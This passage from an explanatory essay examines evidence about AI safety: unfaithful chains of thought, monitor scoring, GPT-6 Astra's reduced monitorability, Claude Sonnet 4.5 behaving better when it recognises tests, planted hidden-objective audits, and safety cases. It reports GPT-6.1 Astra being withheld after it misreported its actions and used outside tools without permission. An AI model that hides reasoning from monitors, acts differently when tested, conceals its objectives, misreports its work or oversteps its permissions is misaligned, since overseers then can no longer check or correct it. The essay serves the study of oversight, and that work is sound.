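Some answers change by chance, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose that over 100 questions with four options, 30 answers move to the hinted option and 8 move to one of the other two options. That is about 4 chance changes per option, so the hint probably accounts for about 26 of the 30 changes. If the chain of thought mentions the hint in 13 cases, the corrected rate is 13/26, or 50 per cent.

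*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, reports the results of this test with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. Both models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. The researchers also trained models in artificial settings that rewarded them for following a planted cue to a wrong answer. The models learned to follow the cue almost every time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

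Those models are now old, and the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The test also has limits. A chain of thought that omits a hint that changed the answer is certainly incomplete, but one that mentions the hint may still contain other reasoning that is wrong or irrelevant. A model can also easily use a hint without writing out any steps, but it may need to write them out to solve a long problem, and the text is then likely to reveal more. Chen and colleagues concluded that reading chains of thought is a promising way to notice bad behaviour but not enough to rule it out.

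### Less readable reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

Developers now more often measure monitorability, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. The monitor is usually another language model. Monitorability is less demanding than faithfulness, since a chain of thought can leave out much of the model's computation and still show that the model is about to cheat.

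In *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, Guan and colleagues scored monitors by multiplying two rates:

score = (share of bad cases flagged) × (share of harmless cases passed)

The score is the share of bad cases a monitor flags multiplied by the share of harmless cases it passes. A monitor that flags 80 per cent of the bad cases and passes 90 per cent of the harmless ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, because it passes no harmless cases.

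OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and reported that it was less monitorable than earlier models. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack, citing the system card, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, and significantly lower monitorability than Sol at most output lengths. Comparing outputs of similar length matters because a longer chain of thought gives the monitor more to read.

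According to the crypto news site Forkast, the card reports that control rose from 16.1 per cent in Sol to 60.9 per cent in Astra. If these figures are right, Astra can shape its reasoning text on request far more often than Sol could. A chain of thought is useful as evidence largely because the model needs it to complete the task. The more freely a model can alter the text and still complete the task, the less the text shows about how the model reached its answer.

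OpenAI based these findings largely on tests in which it instructed Astra to avoid detection, so they show what the model can do when instructed but do not measure how often it hides anything in normal use. OpenAI also found no sign of reasoning concealed inside ordinary, unrelated text.

Part of the concern is about Astra's design, which reportedly uses a looped transformer. This kind of model passes its internal state through the same layers several times before producing the next piece of text, so it can do more of its computation without putting it into text. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard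 for monitorability.

### Counts that depend on readable reasoning

A fall in monitorability also affects other safety figures. One of them is the rate of what OpenAI calls verbalised metagaming, in which a chain of thought discusses how somebody will grade, reward or monitor the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) was revised six days after publication to stress that the measure covers only what appears in the text. The rate that an evaluator sees is therefore

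observed rate = true rate × share of cases in which the text mentions it

If a model takes the grading into account in 20 per cent of tasks and mentions this in its text half the time, the observed rate is 10 per cent. If a new model does so just as often but mentions it a quarter of the time, the observed rate is 5 per cent, and the new model wrongly appears to take the grading into account half as often.

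The same question applies to OpenAI's evidence that Astra is better aligned, meaning that it behaves more as its developers and users intend. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Some of this behaviour, such as deleting a file without permission, appears in the record of actions regardless of what the model writes. But if some flags depended on the chain of thought, the lower count could partly reflect less readable reasoning. To judge this, an outside reader would need separate counts for flags based on actions alone and flags based on reasoning.

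### Altering an internal state in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic faced a related problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. In about 13 per cent of the transcripts from one set of automated tests, the model wrote that it seemed to be in a test. It behaved better than earlier models in these tests, but perhaps only because it recognised them. Its chain of thought was not enough to tell whether this was the reason, because a model may recognise that a scenario is artificial without writing so.

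The system card therefore describes an experiment on the model's activations, the internal numbers that the previous section explained how to read and overwrite. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts, one of which looked like a test while the other looked like real use. They then calculated the average difference between the activations h for the two kinds:

v = mean(h for test-like prompts) − mean(h for realistic prompts)

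The result v is a direction in the model's activations that represents, at least roughly, the difference between a test and real use. While the model worked through a test scenario, the researchers subtracted a multiple of this direction,

h′ = h − αv

and counted how often the model misbehaved. As a control, they did the same with random directions, since any large change to the activations may disrupt the model.

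Some invented figures show why the experiment needs both this control and a comparison with an earlier model.

| Condition | Misbehaviour in 200 runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 2 | 1% |
| Random direction subtracted | 4 | 2% |
| Test direction subtracted | 16 | 8% |
| Earlier model, unaltered | 60 | 30% |

The control shows that one point of the seven-point rise comes from disturbing the model rather than from the loss of the test signal. The last row shows that recognising tests explains only a small part of the 29-point improvement over the earlier model.

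Anthropic's actual results were similar. Suppressing these representations made misbehaviour more common in some of the tests, but still less common than in earlier models. Anthropic concluded in the system card that the model's good results were probably due in part, but not entirely, to its recognising tests. Anthropic released the model and has continued this kind of analysis in later system cards.

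Unlike most explanations in the earlier cases, this is evidence from intervening on the model that the company was about to sell. It mainly helped Anthropic decide how far to trust its behavioural tests, and it has gaps even for that purpose. The direction depends on the prompts the researchers wrote. Test-like prompts may also be less plausible or more dramatic than realistic ones, so subtracting the direction may remove several things at once. The model may also represent the test in another way that the subtraction leaves intact.

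A developer can also address the same problem by making the test scenarios more realistic, which doesn't require looking inside the model. Orgad and colleagues criticise interpretability papers for often omitting comparisons with such simpler methods. They cite a benchmark in which changing the prompt or training the model further often controlled its behaviour better than altering its internal states.

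According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI uses classifiers that monitor a model's internal state as it works and pass suspicious cases to an automated investigator, which can alert staff. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring, which includes reading chains of thought, uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

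The second stage is necessary because serious misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 100 tasks in a million involve it, and a classifier flags 90 of them along with 1 per cent of the rest. It then raises about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. An alarm is a reason to examine the task, much as an odd attribution was for the bank's validator, but it does not explain what the model was doing.

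### Audits of models with a planted flaw

An audit that finds nothing wrong is informative only if it would probably have found a flaw had there been one. Researchers test this by planting a flaw in a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is. The planted cues tested heat maps in the same way.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known exercise. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to get high ratings by exploiting supposed errors in reward models, the programs that score answers during training. For example, the model put chocolate in recipes where it did not belong. They also trained it not to reveal this objective when asked. Four teams then investigated the model.

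| Teams | What they could use | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Three | The model's weights, its training data and conversations with it | All three |
| One | Conversations with the model only | No |

Anyone who has the weights can examine the model's internal states. The successful teams' techniques included conversations designed to provoke the behaviour, searches of the training data, and sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders break a model's activations into many features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable topic.

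The result is often cited in favour of giving auditors more access, and it does support that. It is weaker evidence for interpretability, because the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and the data contained documents about the supposed errors. Separating the effects of the weights and the data would have required one team with only the weights and another with only the data. The sample of four teams is also very small. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was still a one in four chance that it would be the team with less access.

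*AuditBench*, a 2026 benchmark by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, covers far more cases, with 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user or a secret political loyalty. The models do not disclose these behaviours when asked directly. The researchers replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and varied its tools. The agent succeeded most often with behavioural tools, especially those that used another model to generate many varied prompts for the model under investigation. Tools that examined internal states helped in some cases. Several tools that had worked well by themselves did little to help the agent, apparently because it could not make good use of their output.

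Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that had learned it from written documents were easier to audit than models trained on examples of it. The results are therefore hard to apply to a commercial model, whose flaws may have developed gradually and unintentionally over a long training run. A flaw from a short, narrow course of extra training may leave clearer traces.

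These exercises indicate how much OpenAI and Anthropic could learn by testing each other's models. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026), the companies were negotiating an agreement in September that would let each use the other's commercial models through an ordinary programming interface. Their auditors would have about as much access as the team that failed in 2025. *AuditBench* suggests that they could still discover a lot with enough varied prompts. But they could not run an experiment like the one on Sonnet 4.5, which requires the model's weights.

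### The evidence behind OpenAI's decisions

OpenAI has described the grounds for several of its decisions in 2026.

| Decision | Reported evidence |
|---|---|
| Paused internal access to a model built for long tasks | New kinds of failure during use, which the tests before deployment had missed |
| Released GPT-5.6 | A greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, alongside new safeguards |
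| Released GPT-6 Astra | Better results in alignment tests and lower monitorability, alongside wider monitoring |
| Withheld GPT-6.1 Astra | More deception than in Astra, and more actions without permission |

The first decision came before the Astra release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff saw a long-running model fail in ways that no test had covered during limited use inside the company. OpenAI turned these failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sessions and then restored limited access. OpenAI also released GPT-5.6, and reported in the system card that the model tended to go beyond what the user intended.

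The best-documented refusal to release a model is that of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model had become worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects: it was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken, and it carried on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

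Both faults show up in the model's behaviour. An evaluator can find the first by comparing the model's report with the log of its actions, and the second by comparing those actions with the permissions the user gave. Neither comparison requires explaining why the model behaved as it did, and OpenAI cited no circuit or internal representation in its published reasons. It may have used such evidence without mentioning it, but the reported faults would have been sufficient grounds for the decision.

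An explanation could matter more for training later models. OpenAI hopes to build them from the same base model, so it needs to know which part of the training after that stage caused the deception. If it cannot find the cause, it may train the next model until the tests no longer detect deception, without knowing whether the deception is gone.

Monitorability came closer to affecting a release. Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, and OpenAI released it with monitoring of every external task in which the model uses tools. The company acknowledged that the findings showed a need for ways to audit models beyond reading the chain of thought. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross an agreed level of capability,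 and that the proof for the first such level focus on monitorability.

Under that proposal, a company might have to withhold a model because its explanations had become unreliable, even if nobody had seen it misbehave. Such a decision would satisfy Orgad and colleagues' definition. But the proposal does not settle who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play. OpenAI would define the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI has published because they come from the company's internal code.

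### Showing that a mechanism is absent

A developer would like to be able to state that a model contains no mechanism for deceiving its users. Researchers can get fairly direct evidence that a mechanism exists by finding it, altering it and seeing the behaviour change, but no comparable experiment can show that a mechanism is absent.

Behavioural tests can limit how often something happens. If a model completed 54,000 test tasks without a single serious failure, a developer could be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below about

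3 / 54,000 = 1 in 18,000

This is the same rule that limits flight testing. At a million tasks a day, it would allow about 56 serious failures daily. It also assumes that real tasks resemble the tests and that the model behaves the same way in both, which the Sonnet 4.5 experiment called into question. The revised system card for Astra also warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

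A search of the model's internal states has a different weakness, because its value depends on how often such searches succeed. Suppose that a regulator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a particular flaw. An auditor looks for it and finds nothing. If the auditor's methods find 40 per cent of such flaws and never raise a false alarm, the remaining probability is

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90) ≈ 6 per cent

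With methods that find 90 per cent, it would be about 1 per cent. Such detection rates currently come mainly from exercises with planted flaws. The regulator therefore has to assume that auditors find natural flaws about as often as planted ones, which nobody has established.

Removing one mechanism behind a behavior does not prove that no other mechanism can produce it, as with the separate circuits and backup heads in GPT-2 small. A developer who suppresses a representation linked to deception may see deception disappear from the tests while a second route to it remains. If the developer then uses the same representation to check the repaired model, the check will miss the second route too.

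Orgad and colleagues argue that nobody can fully establish a model's alignment without interpretability, because alignment concerns what a model is optimising for and the same behaviour can be consistent with several aims. This is a good argument that behavioural tests are insufficient, but it does not show that present interpretability methods can fully establish alignment. They would have to cover everything a model might compute, whereas an auditor usually starts with a list of suspected mechanisms.

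Anthropic started from this difficulty in 2024, when it sketched what an argument for the safety of a more dangerous model might look like. In its scenario, the developers cannot rule out that the model is able to cause a catastrophe or to deliberately do badly in tests of its abilities. The argument therefore has to work even if the model has these capabilities, for instance by showing that safeguards would limit the harm.

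### OpenAI's proposal for safety cases

Such an argument is called a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. A safety case breaks a general claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each, so a reviewer can see which evidence supports which claim and what would follow if that evidence proved wrong.

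OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because new abilities add complexity, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

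The guidelines cover these areas, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* and thezvi:

| Area | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Training | Check the tasks for ways to earn a reward by cheating, and penalise models that cheat |
| Alignment tests | Track whether the model recognises tests, run worst-case tests, and set results that block further training |
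| Chain of thought | Keep automated graders from seeing it |
| Containment | Attack the company's own isolation measures with models from the current training run, and close the gaps |
| Monitoring | Detect misaligned actions as they happen, alert someone on call and pause the run automatically |
| Records | Store transcripts where nobody can alter them |
| Approval | Record dissent, and obtain approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist |
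| Incidents | Investigate the root cause of misaligned behaviour and publish the findings |

The rule on graders protects the chain of thought as an explanation. If a grader penalized a model for writing about cheating, the model could score better by cheating without writing about it, and training would make the text more agreeable but less informative. The rule removes one known cause of unfaithfulness but cannot guarantee that the chain of thought is faithful.

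Internal explanations have no separate role in these accounts of the guidelines. They could help developers investigate root causes, where the fault is known and a developer can test an explanation by removing the supposed cause. They could also help developers meet the requirement to track whether a model recognises when it is being tested. Present methods are better suited to these tasks, in which the developer is looking for something specific, than to proving that a model has no dangerous mechanism.

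The proposal covers only training, not the use of a model inside or outside the company. It is therefore narrower than a safety case in Feakins and colleagues' sense, which concerns deployment. In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that a model now needs a safety review to move from research to internal use and from there to public release. It also said it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

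Thezvi calls the guidelines far better than current practice but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One objection is that a list of known risks omits those nobody has thought of. Thezvi would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Investigators would then have more cases to learn from and would not have to wait for several safeguards to fail together.

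OpenAI combines several safeguards so that if one fails, the others can limit the harm. As with a landing-system monitor, a reviewer needs to know how well each safeguard works in cases where the others fail. A drop in monitorability weakens one of these safeguards, so the developer should reassess the whole safety argument for each new model.

Nearly all the evidence in such a case comes from the company that wants to train or sell the model. OpenAI chose the tests for Astra, ran them and decided what to publish. Its own Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Anthropic also tested its own model, and its researchers took part in both of the planted-flaw studies. Both companies have reported unwelcome results, which makes their reports more credible, but outsiders cannot use those reports to check whether different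 prompts or tests would have given a different answer.

Outside checks are beginning to develop. According to Rai, OpenAI has indicated it would support giving independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. The most useful access for an outside evaluator would include the model's weights, complete transcripts with their chains of thought, and enough computing power to repeat the developer's experiments with the evaluator's own prompts.
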